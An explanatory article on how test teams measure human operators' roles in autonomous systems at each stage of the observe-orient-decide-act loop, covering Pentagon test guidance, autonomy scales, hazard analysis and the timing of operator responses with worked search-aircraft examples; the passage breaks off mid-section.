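# How tests measure human operators' interaction with autonomous systems at each stage of the observe-orient-decide-act loop

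## What is the observe-orient-decide-act loop, and why do testers use it?

The observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop is a model of how people make decisions in a changing situation. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, devised it to describe military decision-making. Engineers have since applied it to autonomous systems, which are machines such as uncrewed vehicles and aircraft that choose their own actions within a task people have given them. Many of these machines still have an operator, a person who directs or supervises the machine or can intervene in its work. Test teams use the loop to work out where the operator takes part and whether they can still change the outcome.

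### The cycle in a person and in a machine

Tate and Sparrow (2018) describe Boyd's four stages in plain terms in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems*. A person observes by taking in data about the environment and themselves, then orients by using that data to build a mental model of the situation. They decide by identifying possible courses of action and choosing one, and they act by carrying it out.

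A driver approaching a traffic light goes through all four stages in a second or two. She sees the light turn amber and a van in her mirror (observe), realises that the road is wet and the van is too close to stop if she brakes (orient), chooses to carry on rather than brake hard (decide), and keeps her foot on the accelerator (act). Her action changes the situation, so the cycle starts again with something new to observe, perhaps a pedestrian stepping off the kerb. A mistake at one stage can also affect the later ones. If she never looked in the mirror, she might brake with perfect skill and still cause a collision, and anyone who studied only her braking would miss the error.

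Tate and Sparrow of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, define autonomous systems as those that "implement a nontrivial OODA loop of their own". The word "nontrivial" excludes devices such as thermostats, which read a temperature and switch a heater but do almost nothing in between. An autonomous system maintains a world model, a software picture of its surroundings and its own state, and uses it to generate courses of action and choose among them. Tate and Sparrow call these machine abilities perception, reasoning and selection, as a reminder that they differ from human thought.

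So when a person supervises such a machine, the human's cycle and the machine's cycle run at the same time. The operator observes both the machine and the world, often through a screen. A command from the operator is an action in the human's cycle and an input to the observe stage of the machine's cycle.

### Developmental and operational testing

Test and evaluation means running planned trials of a system and judging from them whether it does its job. US defence practice divides this work into developmental and operational testing. Developmental testing runs throughout a system's acquisition, helps engineers with the design and verifies that the product meets its technical specifications, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF). Operational testing concentrates on tactics and operating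 concepts. According to Tate and Sparrow, its purpose is to find out whether the system is effective and suitable when its intended users carry out their missions with it.

A developmental test of an operator's warning display might check that an alert reaches the screen within the specified time. An operational test would have a working crew use the display during a mission and observe whether they respond usefully to the alert.

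Tate and Sparrow divide the purposes of developmental testing into characterisation (finding out what the system does), diagnosis (finding out why it misbehaves) and certification (determining whether it has reached an interim goal). They warn against expecting one test event to serve all three purposes, and note that a physician orders different blood tests for a routine check-up than for a particular set of symptoms.

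Developmental testers are supposed to establish how the system performs, and operational testers then confirm that it works in users' hands. Autonomy weakens the assumption behind this split, because when people and machine share the thinking, the way they share it is part of the design. Tate and Sparrow therefore conclude that representative users have to take part far earlier and more often than is usual. They give the example of early autopilots, which engineers found fairly easy to build to hold a bearing and an altitude. Finding a way for pilots and autopilots to work together without occasionally crashing an airplane was much harder.

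### In, on and out of the loop

Three standard terms describe how much say the operator has. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines them as follows:

- **Human in the loop:** the system recommends, and a person must approve or reject the recommendation before the system acts.
- **Human on the loop:** the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and intervenes when necessary.
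- **Human out of the loop:** the system operates with no human oversight or intervention.

These labels apply to a task at a given moment, and one machine may pass through all three in a single mission. The department's example of a change of role is an autonomous ground vehicle that navigates clear roads without oversight. When it detects a construction crew ahead, it pulls over, stops and signals a control room, where a remote operator guides it through the temporary one-lane stretch. It then returns to full autonomy. The three labels are coarse even for this example, because the operator guiding the vehicle does more than approve or reject recommendations.

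Testing takes more work when roles change. Testers have to evaluate the vehicle with and without the operator, as well as the handovers in both directions. They also have to find out what happens when the vehicle stops and signals for help but nobody answers.

A label also describes only what the operator is permitted to do. The department's guidebook gives the example of missile defence, where an operator who reviews each engagement may have too little time to respond effectively between the detection of an incoming munition and its arrival. The operator may also trust the system blindly or not at all, and in either case the review does not add the intended human judgement. A test therefore has to establish whether an operator with a formal veto can use it effectively.

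### Why testers adopted the loop

If the missile operator's veto fails in a trial, the data may have reached the screen late. The operator may have misread it, read it correctly but accepted a bad recommendation, or made the right choice but sent the command too late. Each failure needs a different remedy, but recording only that the veto failed does not show which one occurred. Testers use the loop to assign each failure to a stage.

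The same reasoning applies to the machine. Tate and Sparrow describe a target-cueing system that sometimes fails to warn its human teammates of a certain type of threat. The sensors may not detect the threat, the perception software may misidentify it, the reasoning software may rank it as unimportant, or the selection software may fail to select it for reporting. From outside, testers can see only that no warning came, so Tate and Sparrow conclude that they need instruments inside the software to record what happens at each step.

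In its 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense names testing the OODA loop as one of two overarching challenges in testing autonomous systems. The main technical reason is that the stages depend on one another. A delay, a noisy signal or a miscalibrated sensor in one stage can grow into a serious problem in later stages, so a system can fail even though every component passed its own test. Testers who give each component ideal inputs will therefore overestimate how well the whole system performs.

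Splitting the cycle also helps testers plan. The department's example is an autonomous undersea vehicle. Observing and acting bring the vehicle into contact with the sea, while orienting and deciding happen entirely in software. Testers can therefore simulate the physical world and test orienting and deciding in far more situations than they could with a real vehicle, provided they later check the results against real hardware.

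The scheme covers the operator unevenly. At the observe stage, human commands and messages are among the inputs that testers must vary. At the orient stage, the operator's awareness and training add to the system's ability to interpret what its sensors collect, so the department wants testers to examine the quality and delay of displays and to allow for differences in experience. At the decide stage, the text says that people may oversee some decisions, but all eight test challenges listed there concern the machine's software and behaviour. At the act stage, human interaction "may or may not be part of this phase".

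Guidance from the Pentagon's AI office starts from the other end, with the person. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2024), announced a set of test frameworks in May of that year, covering AI models, human systems integration, systems integration and operational testing. Human systems integration is the work of fitting a system to the people who use it. The framework on that subject, dated April 2024, presents the OODA loop as a familiar framing and ties its stages to three things that an operator needs to be able to do:

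- understand and predict the situation;
- decide well where and how to use the system;
- get the system to do what the operator intends.

Observing and orienting most naturally fit the first need, deciding the second, and acting the third. The office also maps 13 human-factors concepts to the stages, which gives testers a starting list of things to measure.

The loop is useful to testers partly because the commanders who read test results already know its vocabulary. Critics dispute that human thinking divides into four measurable steps, and the loop's familiarity is not evidence that it does. The loop also does not supply the measures. The Department of Defense acknowledges in the guidebook that its models and measures of human-autonomy teaming, in which people and autonomous systems work as a team, "are not yet comprehensive or mature". It considers questionnaires about users' impressions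 insufficient, and says that traditional measures such as reaction time and accuracy may miss much of what a person contributes in a complicated mission. It adds that current metrics rely on single-use test cases and do not establish how to measure a team's effectiveness.

### What the rules require, and whether they still stand

The guidebook and the CDAO framework are advisory. According to a slide by CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, instructions and manuals set out what testers must do, and guidebooks explain how to do it. The guidebook states that it "is not a directive". It covers only military systems that act physically in the world, which excludes software that only advises a human decision-maker.

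The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024, sets binding rules for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It does not use the OODA loop, but its requirements for evaluating operators cover many of the same abilities. Testers must evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions across its operating envelope (the range of conditions it is meant to handle) and when it leaves that envelope. They must evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent unintended outcomes. They must also evaluate usability, users' confidence in the system, the instructions users receive and the effectiveness of the human-machine team.

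The manual sets no pass mark for any of these, so a test agency has to decide how often a user's predictions must be right, or how quickly the user must react. In this part of the manual, "workload" means how much work the system can handle, whereas human-factors researchers use the word for the demands on the person.

A larger gap is that the manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples. Until test procedures mature, it excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or other content; reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards; and "other advanced types of AI". It nevertheless requires test plans to allow for "hallucinations", which its glossary defines as nonsensical or unfaithful generated content. The requirement to test whether operators can predict what a system will do does not cover generative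 systems, although their operators need that ability at least as much. The guidebook has no similar exclusion, but programmes do not have to follow it.

All three documents appear to be current as of mid-2026. The department has called itself the Department of War since late 2025, and its *DoW Manuals & Publications* still listed Manual 5000.101 in July 2026 with its original date and no changes. In June, the *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the department's acquisition university, showed no replacement for the manual's parent instruction, 5000.98. The log is weak evidence by itself, since it also omits the September 2025 guidebook. That guidebook takes its baseline from Instruction 5000.89, which the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) still cited as authority in February. The CDAO's announcement of its frameworks was still online in July.

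The guidebook is the most likely of the three to change, because its authors intend to update it relatively often, but updates may be slow. The office behind it held its first workshop on testing autonomous systems in 2015 and scheduled the guidebook for 2024, according to the Department of War's *Autonomous Systems* page, but the September 2025 edition came out a year late.

*Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported in August on cuts to the independent weapons testing office, which wrote Manual 5000.101. The Pentagon said the cuts would save money, while critics warned of costly mistakes. In October, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found that the office overseeing the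 military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its 10 authorised posts as of February. The manual's requirements have not changed, but without the public reports, outsiders will find it harder to tell how thoroughly testers examine the operator's role.

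## How do testers find the points where the operator enters the loop?

Testers have to map a task before they can measure the operator's part in it. They list the work, assign each piece to a person or a machine, and draw the operator's and the system's decision cycles side by side. They then mark each interaction point, where information or a command passes between operator and system, and record its direction and the stage at both ends. For example, they would draw an alert from an uncrewed aircraft as an arrow from the aircraft's decide stage to the operator's observe stage.

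In a hypothetical example, an uncrewed aircraft searches the sea where a ferry has sunk. Its software detects a shape in the camera image that may be a survivor and proposes leaving the search pattern to descend for a closer look. An operator on a rescue ship sees the image, a confidence score and the fuel state, then approves or rejects the diversion. If she approves it, she can still abort the descent.

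### Listing the work and assigning it

*Task Analysis*, a conference paper on human systems engineering, describes a method with three levels. Analysts start with the mission, identifying the requirements that depend on human performance. They then break the system's work into functions and assign each one to the operator or the system. At the lowest level, they describe individual tasks, including the information the operator needs and the performance figures for checking the system against its requirements. For the search aircraft, finding survivors is the mission, identifying objects in the water is a function, and judging whether a bright shape is a lifejacket or a plastic drum is a task.

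Function allocation covers work, authority and responsibility, and each can be assigned to a different person or system. The search operator might be responsible for keeping the aircraft clear of a rescue helicopter but have no authority over the aircraft's altitude once the descent begins. Testers will miss this mismatch if they record only who does each job.

A task list also tends to leave out work that produces no command or log entry, sometimes called invisible work. Between alerts, the search operator listens to the coordination centre on the radio, remembers which sectors a patrol boat has already covered, and considers whether ten minutes without an alert mean that the sea is empty or that the lens has fogged. Automation often creates such work. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, point out that automation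 changes people's work rather than just replacing it. The detection software relieves the operator of scanning the sea, but she now has to judge alerts and notice when the software has gone wrong. Testers can find this work by watching representative users and asking them what they were doing between button presses.

### Drawing the two loops side by side

In *Interactive OODA Processes for Operational Joint Human-Machine Intelligence*, Blaha (2018) treated a human-machine team as two interacting loops. Blaha also warned that the usual four-box diagram leaves out much of Boyd's model, in which information flows back from later stages to earlier ones. For example, a person at the decide stage may choose to gather more information instead of acting, which returns them to the observe stage.

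If testers draw only "approve" and "reject" on the search aircraft's map, they have nowhere to record an operator's request for a second image, and the extra seconds she takes will look like hesitation.

LaMonica, Drnec and Miller drew paired loops in a 2022 conference paper on military aviation command and control. The person and the machine each follow their own cycle, possibly at very different speeds, and arrows mark where they share information. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, call these drawings OODA² diagrams. They considered them a strong foundation, but found that analysts still needed a defined process around them and a systematic list of ways in which an exchange can fail. Their extended method has five steps:

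1. Draw the activity as a chart with a separate lane for each participant.
2. Mark every arrow that crosses between a human action and a machine action.
3. Go through a general list of possible failures for each of those arrows.
4. Rewrite the relevant failures in terms of the particular system.
5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

Every arrow ends at the receiver's observe stage, because a message has no effect until the receiver takes it in. Where an arrow starts depends partly on convention. Larwood and colleagues list one exchange that runs from the controller's decide stage to the machine, but a team that counts a button press as an action would start the same arrow at the act stage. Either convention works, but teams that use different ones cannot compare their times for each stage.

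The worked example is an imaginary air traffic control system. An aircraft asks for an unplanned landing, and both the controller and an AI assistant work out where to fit it into the landing sequence. The controller may accept the assistant's recommendation or use their own plan. A real incident in December 2023 inspired the scenario. A controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it declared a fuel emergency.

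For the exchange in which the controller receives the recommended sequence, Larwood and colleagues list these failures:

| Stages and direction | General failure | Failure in this system |
|---|---|---|
| Machine decide → human observe | Output is unstable | The recommended sequence keeps changing |
| Machine decide → human observe | Output is not understandable in time | The controller cannot make sense of the recommendation |
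| Machine decide → human observe | Output is not understandable in time | The controller needs too long to work it out |

The general failures come from putting a set of questions to each exchange. Six of them concern the machine's output:

- **Accuracy:** how likely is an acceptable response?
- **Bias:** do the unacceptable responses follow a pattern?
- **Variability:** does the same input always produce the same response?
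- **Stability:** does a small change in the input cause a large change in the output?
- **Uncertainty:** how does the system handle doubtful inputs, and how does it report its own confidence?
- **Robustness:** does performance decline gradually near the edge of the conditions the system was designed for?

In a bias failure, the search aircraft's software might mostly miss people in dark clothing. In a stability failure, its alert might flicker on and off as waves pass over the swimmer. Whether the operator uses the output as the designer intended is a separate question.

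Larwood and colleagues trace the incomprehensible recommendation forwards and find that the controller may learn to ignore the assistant, or may follow its advice without understanding it. They also trace it backwards and find that unusual data, or software that reacts too strongly to small changes, could be the cause. A designer could make the recommendation flicker less by having the software wait until the input has moved well past the threshold before changing it.

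The example is a demonstration on paper. Larwood and colleagues did not compare their predicted failures with actual failures in a working system, so nobody knows what share of real problems the method would catch. They offer no fixed procedure for the tracing step, and they intend the method to supplement ordinary human-factors and safety engineering.

### Rating autonomy at each stage

Two systems can have identical arrows in a diagram but give the operator very different amounts of authority. An "approve" button and a "veto" button each send one command from the operator to the machine, but if the operator does nothing, a system that needs approval waits, while a system that allows a veto goes ahead.

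Engineers have long used numbered scales to describe such differences. The best known is a ten-level scale by Thomas Sheridan, a supervisory control researcher, which runs from a computer that offers no help to one that acts while ignoring the human. Proud, Hart and Mrozinski (2003), in *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy*, noticed that levels 2 to 4 concern who makes the decision, while levels 5 to 9 concern how the computer carries it out, so the scale measures two different things with one number.

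Parasuraman and colleagues had separated the work into four types: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and action, and implementing the action. Proud and colleagues, who were designing flight-management software at NASA for a planned crewed spacecraft, saw how closely these matched Boyd's stages. They wrote an eight-level scale for each stage, and four of the levels give an idea of the range:

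| Level | Observe | Orient | Decide | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person alone gathers and monitors data | Person does all analysis and interpretation | Person ranks the options unaided | Only the person can execute |
| 3 | Computer displays everything unfiltered; person is the main monitor | Computer does most of the analysis; person interprets | Both rank the options; the person's ranking counts | Computer executes after approval |
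| 5 | Computer filters the data but does not prioritise them | Computer interprets; person shadows it | Computer ranks the options and shows all results with reasons | Person has a limited time to veto |
| 8 | Computer displays nothing | Computer does not display its result | Computer does not display its ranking | Computer executes and allows no interaction |

A tester can work out from a rating which exchanges should exist. Level 3 at the act stage requires an approval command, and level 5 requires a warning, a countdown and a veto. Where the specification says that a person "shadows" the computer, that person follows its work in case something goes wrong. A command log won't show this work until the person intervenes.

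The NASA team chose a level of autonomy for each function using a questionnaire that produces two limits, the highest level that people would trust and the highest level that the balance of costs and benefits would justify. The designer adopts the lower of the two. For abandoning a launch while the vehicle is still on the pad, the results were 4.00 for monitoring the situation, 5.84 for making the decision and 6.63 for carrying it out, differences that a single rating for "pad abort" would have hidden.

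The scores are less precise than their decimals suggest. Proud and colleagues had not calibrated the questionnaire against the scale, so they used the scores to rank functions. They also warned that a 5 for acting does not involve the same costs or training needs as a 5 for orienting. In their sample results, all but one of the observing functions have a trust limit of exactly 4.00, which looks more like a ceiling in the scoring than separate judgements. They concluded that deciding tended to be the least autonomous stage in every phase of flight, but in their figures observing scores lower before launch and during ascent.

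The scale is still useful for describing an existing system. The search aircraft filters and prioritises its images, interprets them, and shows the operator a short list of options with reasons, which puts it at about level 6 for observing, orienting and deciding. It diverts only after the operator approves, which is level 3 for acting. She sees mainly what the software has selected, so her veto can't help a swimmer the software failed to detect, even though most people would say that her approval role puts her in the loop.

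Researchers disagree about what "in the loop" requires. The Pentagon's definition requires only that a person approve or reject each recommendation. Couch and Miller (2025), in *Ethical Human-AI Agent Interface Considerations*, require the person to take part in every stage, work in parallel with the machine and be able to compare their own decision with the machine's. A person on the loop watches at the point of decision and may see only some of the information. An operator who clicks "approve" without forming her own view satisfies the Pentagon's definition but not Couch and Miller's.

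Couch and Miller also conclude that a machine cannot speed up a single decision while a person is in the loop for it, because people may need seconds or minutes to complete a cycle that the machine could finish much sooner. They suggest dividing the decisions instead. In their example of identifying an unknown aircraft, the pilot is in the loop for the final identification but only on the loop while software combines the sensor data and makes a recommendation.

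Definitions also differ on timed approvals, in which the automation proceeds with its own proposal if the person does not choose in time. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) adds a loop status to each level of the NASA scale and classes this arrangement, level 4, as in the loop. By the Pentagon's definition, the person is on the loop. Testers can avoid the disagreement by recording what the system does when the operator does not respond.

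The same researchers designed a control scheme for uncrewed naval boats that uses different levels at different stages. The boats would gather and interpret information at level 6 and rank possible actions at level 4. Routine manoeuvres could go ahead automatically, but safety-critical actions would need approval. The researchers consulted only four naval experts, who preferred varying the level by stage to keeping it uniform. Van Tuijn and colleagues say the claimed benefits still need proper evaluation, and they list confusion over who is in control among the likely drawbacks.

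### Searching for missing and mistimed commands

Paired loops and autonomy scales help testers examine exchanges that somebody has already identified. If the designers forgot to give the operator a piece of information, there may be no arrow to examine. System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, is a safety method that can expose such gaps. Analysts draw a control structure, a diagram of who can command whom and what feedback comes back. They then go through each command and ask when it could lead to harm. There are four kinds of unsafe control action, shown here with commands from the search operator:

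- **The controller does not give a needed command.** The operator fails to abort when a helicopter crosses the aircraft's path.
- **The controller gives a command that causes a hazard.** She approves a diversion when the aircraft has too little fuel to return.
- **The command comes too early, too late or out of order.** She approves the diversion after the current has carried the swimmer out of view.
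- **The command stops too soon or lasts too long.** She steers the camera by hand and releases it before the software has locked on to the swimmer.

Testers next ask why a sensible operator might do each of these things. Bowers and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, teach this step with the X-47B, an uncrewed aircraft that operates from carriers. In their scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel, but its software abandons the landing because it calculates that the crosswind is too strong. The software has no direct crosswind measurement and has estimated the wind from the aircraft's sideways motion at altitude.

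The remote operator could force a landing, but she expects the aircraft to land normally because she has a report that the wind on the ground is acceptable and the aircraft's feedback includes nothing about crosswind. When it aborts, she may request another landing, which the software will abort again. Her request and the software's abort are both reasonable given the information available to each, and the remedy is to add an exchange of information that was missing from the diagram.

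Bowers, a flight test engineer with the US Air Force, and Thomas, an engineer at MIT, applied the method to a real test programme. In July 2023, machine-learning software flew the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft, for the first time. Developers had trained the software by reinforcement learning in simulation. The analysts assumed that the software could do anything at any time, rather than trying to predict its behaviour, and asked whether the people and safeguards around it could cope.

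Their control structure included four people: a remote pilot, an operator who loaded the software's tasks, a test conductor and the pilot of a crewed chase aircraft. These four did much of their coordinating by voice, so the aircraft's data alone would leave out part of the human loop.

The most important finding for the operator was that the remote pilot could see whether "autonomy mode" was on but had no direct indication of what the software was doing. The mode could be on when the software was not flying the aircraft. Bowers and Thomas describe the scenarios that followed from this confusion as potentially catastrophic in the abstract of an earlier paper, which MIT AeroAstro (2023) reprinted in *“Safety implications of autonomous vehicles” wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium*. They also found new risks in the scripted manoeuvre that was meant to make the return to human control safe.

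Other findings concerned the safeguards. The flight computer limited each of the software's commands separately, so it could not block a dangerous combination of commands that were individually acceptable. The test team also could not easily adjust the limits at which the aircraft would automatically disconnect the software. They therefore could not test the disconnection without flying the aircraft to its real limits.

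The team began this analysis after the usual airworthiness and safety assessments, so the hazards it found were ones those assessments had missed. This is good evidence that the extra work was worth doing, but weaker evidence for this particular method. The analysis took 11 days, including training, and no second group spent the same time on a different technique. The design was already fixed, so the team had to handle some problems through test procedures, which Bowers and Thomas call "band-aids". They recommend doing the analysis during design.

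A thorough analysis can also produce more scenarios than anyone can test. In *A Model-Based and System-Theoretic Approach*, Pennington (2024) applied an extended version of the method to an uncrewed aircraft that accompanies a crewed one. She identified 290 loss scenarios and causal factors and drew 83 design considerations from them. A test team with a few days of flying has to choose which scenarios to test, and can reasonably start with the interaction points where a failure would do the most harm.

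### Choosing what to record

Once testers know where the exchanges are, they have to decide what to measure at each one. The Department of Defense points them to the AI office's mapping of 13 concepts. In its discussion of the loop, it also singles out four factors: cognitive workload, calibrated trust (trust that matches how reliable the system is), communication between human and machine, and shared situational awareness.

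For the search aircraft, communication matters most obviously when the alert reaches the screen, and situational awareness when the operator works out what the shape is and how much fuel remains. Trust affects whether she accepts the proposal. Workload can cause problems at any stage, since a busy operator may miss the alert, misread it or abort too late. None of the four factors is limited to one stage, so testers should treat this kind of mapping as a prompt for choosing measures.

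In a 2021 framework for assessing human-machine teams, the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) said that testers who assess a person's attention and judgement should also assess how the machine processes information and makes decisions. If the search operator rejects a proposal, the tester can learn little from her choice without knowing what the software had detected, what it showed her and whether a survivor was really there.

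The table below gives a basic recording plan for the search aircraft, arranged by the operator's stage in the loop. The times in it are useful only if the clocks on the aircraft and at the control station are synchronized.

| Operator's stage | Interaction point | Event to log | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Aircraft sends an alert and image | Software detects the object; alert reaches the screen; operator opens it | Delay at each step; share of alerts noticed |
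| Observe | Coordination centre gives information by radio | Message begins and ends; operator replies | Share of messages received correctly; alerts missed during calls |
| Orient | Aircraft displays its identification, confidence and fuel state | Contents of the screen; operator's answers about the situation | Agreement between her answers and the true situation |
| Decide | Operator asks for another image | Request sent; new image received | Added delay; change in the accuracy of her choice |
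| Decide | Aircraft proposes a diversion for approval | Proposal; operator's choice or silence; what the object really was | Share of sound proposals accepted and unsound ones rejected |
| Act | Operator sends an abort command | Command sent; command received; aircraft begins to climb | Time left before the abort would have been useless |
| Act | Control passes between software and operator | Who has control; who the operator believes has control | Share of handovers in which the two agree |

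## How is the operator's time measured?

Testers measure an operator's time with an event log, which lists what happened during a trial and when. They subtract each timestamp from the next to get the duration of each stage. They then compare the total with the time the situation allowed, because a ten-second response may be fast enough for one task but too slow for another.

### From an event log to stage durations

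In a hypothetical trial of the search aircraft, the test team floats a dummy in the sea at a known position. The clock starts when the dummy enters the camera's view.

| Time (s) | Event | Source of the timestamp | Seconds since previous event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Dummy enters the camera's view | Positions of dummy and aircraft | – |
| 2.0 | Software detects a shape | Software log | 2.0 |
| 3.5 | Alert appears on the operator's screen | Screen recording | 1.5 |
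| 6.5 | Operator opens the alert | Mouse click | 3.0 |
| 11.0 | Operator asks for a second image | Mouse click | 4.5 |
| 19.0 | Operator approves the diversion | Mouse click | 8.0 |
| 19.5 | Control station sends the command | Radio log | 0.5 |
| 21.0 | Aircraft begins to turn | Flight data | 1.5 |

The system took 3.5 seconds to raise the alert, the operator took 15.5 seconds to answer it, and the system needed another 2 seconds to act.

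Testers can observe all eight events directly, but timing some of them takes preparation. On a real search nobody knows when a survivor came into view, so testers can measure the first interval only if they placed the target themselves. The alert's timestamp should come from the screen, since the software may log an alert as sent before the operator can see it. She looked at the alert before she clicked on it, and an eye tracker, a camera that follows her gaze, can time that first look, although looking at an alert does not prove that she noticed it.

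Badly synchronised clocks distort some stages more than others. If the aircraft's clock is one second ahead of the control station's, the delay between detection and alert will look one second too short, and the delay between command and turn will look one second too long. These errors cancel in the total, so a plausible total does not prove that the stage durations are right.

The log doesn't record when the operator stopped orienting (working out what the shape was) and began deciding what to do, so that boundary can only be inferred. She did both between 6.5 and 19 seconds, and she went back to observing when she requested another image.

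Fern, Rorie and colleagues had the same problem when they timed remote pilots avoiding other aircraft in *An Evaluation of Detect and Avoid (DAA) Displays for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. They could roughly mark when a pilot detected a threat and when the pilot carried out a manoeuvre, but the pilot could be choosing the manoeuvre at any time between the alert and the final command. They therefore compared displays. Pilots with better information spent less time at the controls but didn't start using them any sooner, which suggested that they did much of their choosing while entering the manoeuvre.

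Testers could try something similar with the search aircraft by adding a fuel constraint to some trials and attributing the extra time to deciding. This works only if the constraint doesn't change how she interprets the image, and an operator whose aircraft is short of fuel may well study the image harder. It is safer to report the time from opening the alert to approving the diversion as one duration, and to label any further split as an estimate.

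### Calculating the time margin

Whether 21 seconds is fast enough depends on three quantities:

- **Time available** runs from the event to the last moment at which the action would still be useful.
- **Time required** is the time the system and the operator together need to complete the action.
- **Time margin** is the time available minus the time required.

Suppose the aircraft must begin its turn within 40 seconds, or it will have flown too far to find the dummy again. The margin in this trial is 40 − 21 = 19 seconds. Before looking at the operator's times, the team should set the deadline from the aircraft's speed, its height and the current. In practice the deadline would differ from trial to trial, but the ten trials below all use 40 seconds to keep the arithmetic simple. All times are in seconds.

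| Trial | In view to alert | Alert to opened | Opened to approved | Approved to turn | Time required | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 12.5 | 2.0 | 21.0 | +19.0 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 9.5 | 2.0 | 17.0 | +23.0 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 2.0 | 20.0 | +20.0 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 8.5 | 2.0 | 16.0 | +24.0 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 21.0 | 17.0 | 2.0 | 43.0 | −3.0 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 14.5 | 2.0 | 24.0 | +16.0 |
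| 7 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 18.0 | +22.0 |
| 8 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 39.0 | 2.0 | 48.0 | −8.0 |
| 9 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 13.0 | 2.0 | 22.0 | +18.0 |
| 10 | 3.5 | No response | – | – | More than 60 | Below −20 |

In trial 5 the operator was on the radio to the coordination centre when the alert arrived. In trial 8 she asked for three more images. In trial 10 she never opened the alert, and the team ended the trial after 60 seconds.

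### Slow responses and missing ones

The time margin was negative in three of the ten trials, so the aircraft would have lost 30% of the survivors. The nine completed trials took 25.4 seconds on average, which leaves 14.6 seconds to spare, but this average doesn't show the losses because time left over in one rescue doesn't help the survivor in another.

The slow trials also show which improvements are worth making. Software that raised the alert two seconds sooner would lower the average but would not prevent any of the three failures. A louder alarm might have prevented the failure in trial 5, where the operator took 21 seconds to open the alert. If she had opened it after four seconds, she would have had 14 seconds to spare. A louder alarm would not have helped in trial 8, where she saw the alert promptly but could not decide about the image. If she were supervising several aircraft, the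 wait before she opened an alert would also include time spent on the others.

Testers should report the share of trials that missed the deadline and the slowest times, along with the average. Ten trials are too few to estimate that share precisely. If three of the ten miss the deadline, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even after 100 trials with no late responses, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3%.

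In trial 10, the operator had not responded when the team stopped waiting at 60 seconds, so the team knows only that the time required was longer than that. Statisticians call this a censored observation. An analyst who works only with completed responses will drop the trial without noticing, which lowers the failure rate from 30% to 22%. Entering 60 seconds is also wrong, because it treats the operator as having responded at that moment. The trial still counts as a missed deadline, and the analyst can still calculate the median for all ten trials, which is 21.5 seconds, but the mean is unknown.

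Censoring needs more care when a trial stops before the deadline. Suppose the team halts an eleventh trial after 19 seconds because a fishing boat has entered the area, and the operator has not yet approved. Nobody knows whether she would have met the deadline, but the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use for patients who leave a study early, can still use the fact that she had not approved by 19 seconds. Eight of the 11 trials, including this one, were still running at that point. Three of the seven that continued missed the deadline, so the estimated failure rate is 8/11 × 3/7, or 31%. This is valid only if the reason for stopping had nothing to do with the operator. If the test conductor tends to halt trials when she looks confused, the estimated failure rate will be too low.

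The log also cannot show why she did not respond in trial 10. She may have missed the alert, or seen it and judged it not worth opening. The team needs to ask her afterwards, or give her a "reject" button and require her to use it.

### How long remote pilots take to avoid traffic

The most thorough work on this kind of timing concerns uncrewed aircraft that share airspace with crewed ones. A remote pilot cannot see other traffic directly, so a detect-and-avoid system shows nearby aircraft on a screen and alerts the pilot when one may come too close. The pilot must steer away in time to keep a required distance, which regulators call staying "well clear". NASA (2016) divided the time before two aircraft come closest into system delay, the pilot's response, the conversation with air traffic control and the aircraft's manoeuvre.

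NASA's simulator studies measured how long pilots took to respond to alerts. In an experiment by Fern and colleagues, 12 military pilots each flew four 37-minute scenarios in simulated Californian airspace while answering chat messages and dealing with malfunctions. The researchers recorded the time at eight points, from the appearance of the alert to the end of the manoeuvre, and collected responses to 261 alerts.

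On average, pilots began entering a manoeuvre about 19 seconds after the alert. With a basic display, they took another 22.1 seconds to send the final version to the aircraft. With an advanced display, which recommended a manoeuvre and let pilots try out alternatives, they took another 13.2 seconds. The average time from alert to final command was 41.8 seconds with the basic display and 34.0 seconds with the advanced one. Fern and colleagues report a saving of about 14 seconds in their text, but their averages differ by 7.8 seconds.

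The alert came 70 seconds before the aircraft would no longer be well clear. The pilot therefore left an average of 28 seconds when using the basic display, or 36 when using the advanced one, for the aircraft to complete its manoeuvre and for any delay in detecting the other aircraft. These averages do not show how many encounters had a negative margin.

The timestamps also show that people do not work through the steps in a fixed order. Pilots typically called air traffic control after 29 seconds, about ten seconds after they began entering a manoeuvre, so adding the two durations would count the same seconds twice. In 7% of cases, pilots started the manoeuvre before any alert because they had spotted the threat themselves, so their response time is negative when measured from the alert.

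Fern (2016), in *SC-228 Inclusion of DAA Warning Alert for TCAS Interoperability*, compared two later sets of results. In the earlier simulation, a single type of alert covered about the last 70 seconds before the aircraft stopped being well clear. The later simulation split that period between a corrective alert, meaning the pilot had time to consult air traffic control, and a warning alert, meaning the pilot had to manoeuvre at once. The ranges below cover the average times for four display designs in each simulation.

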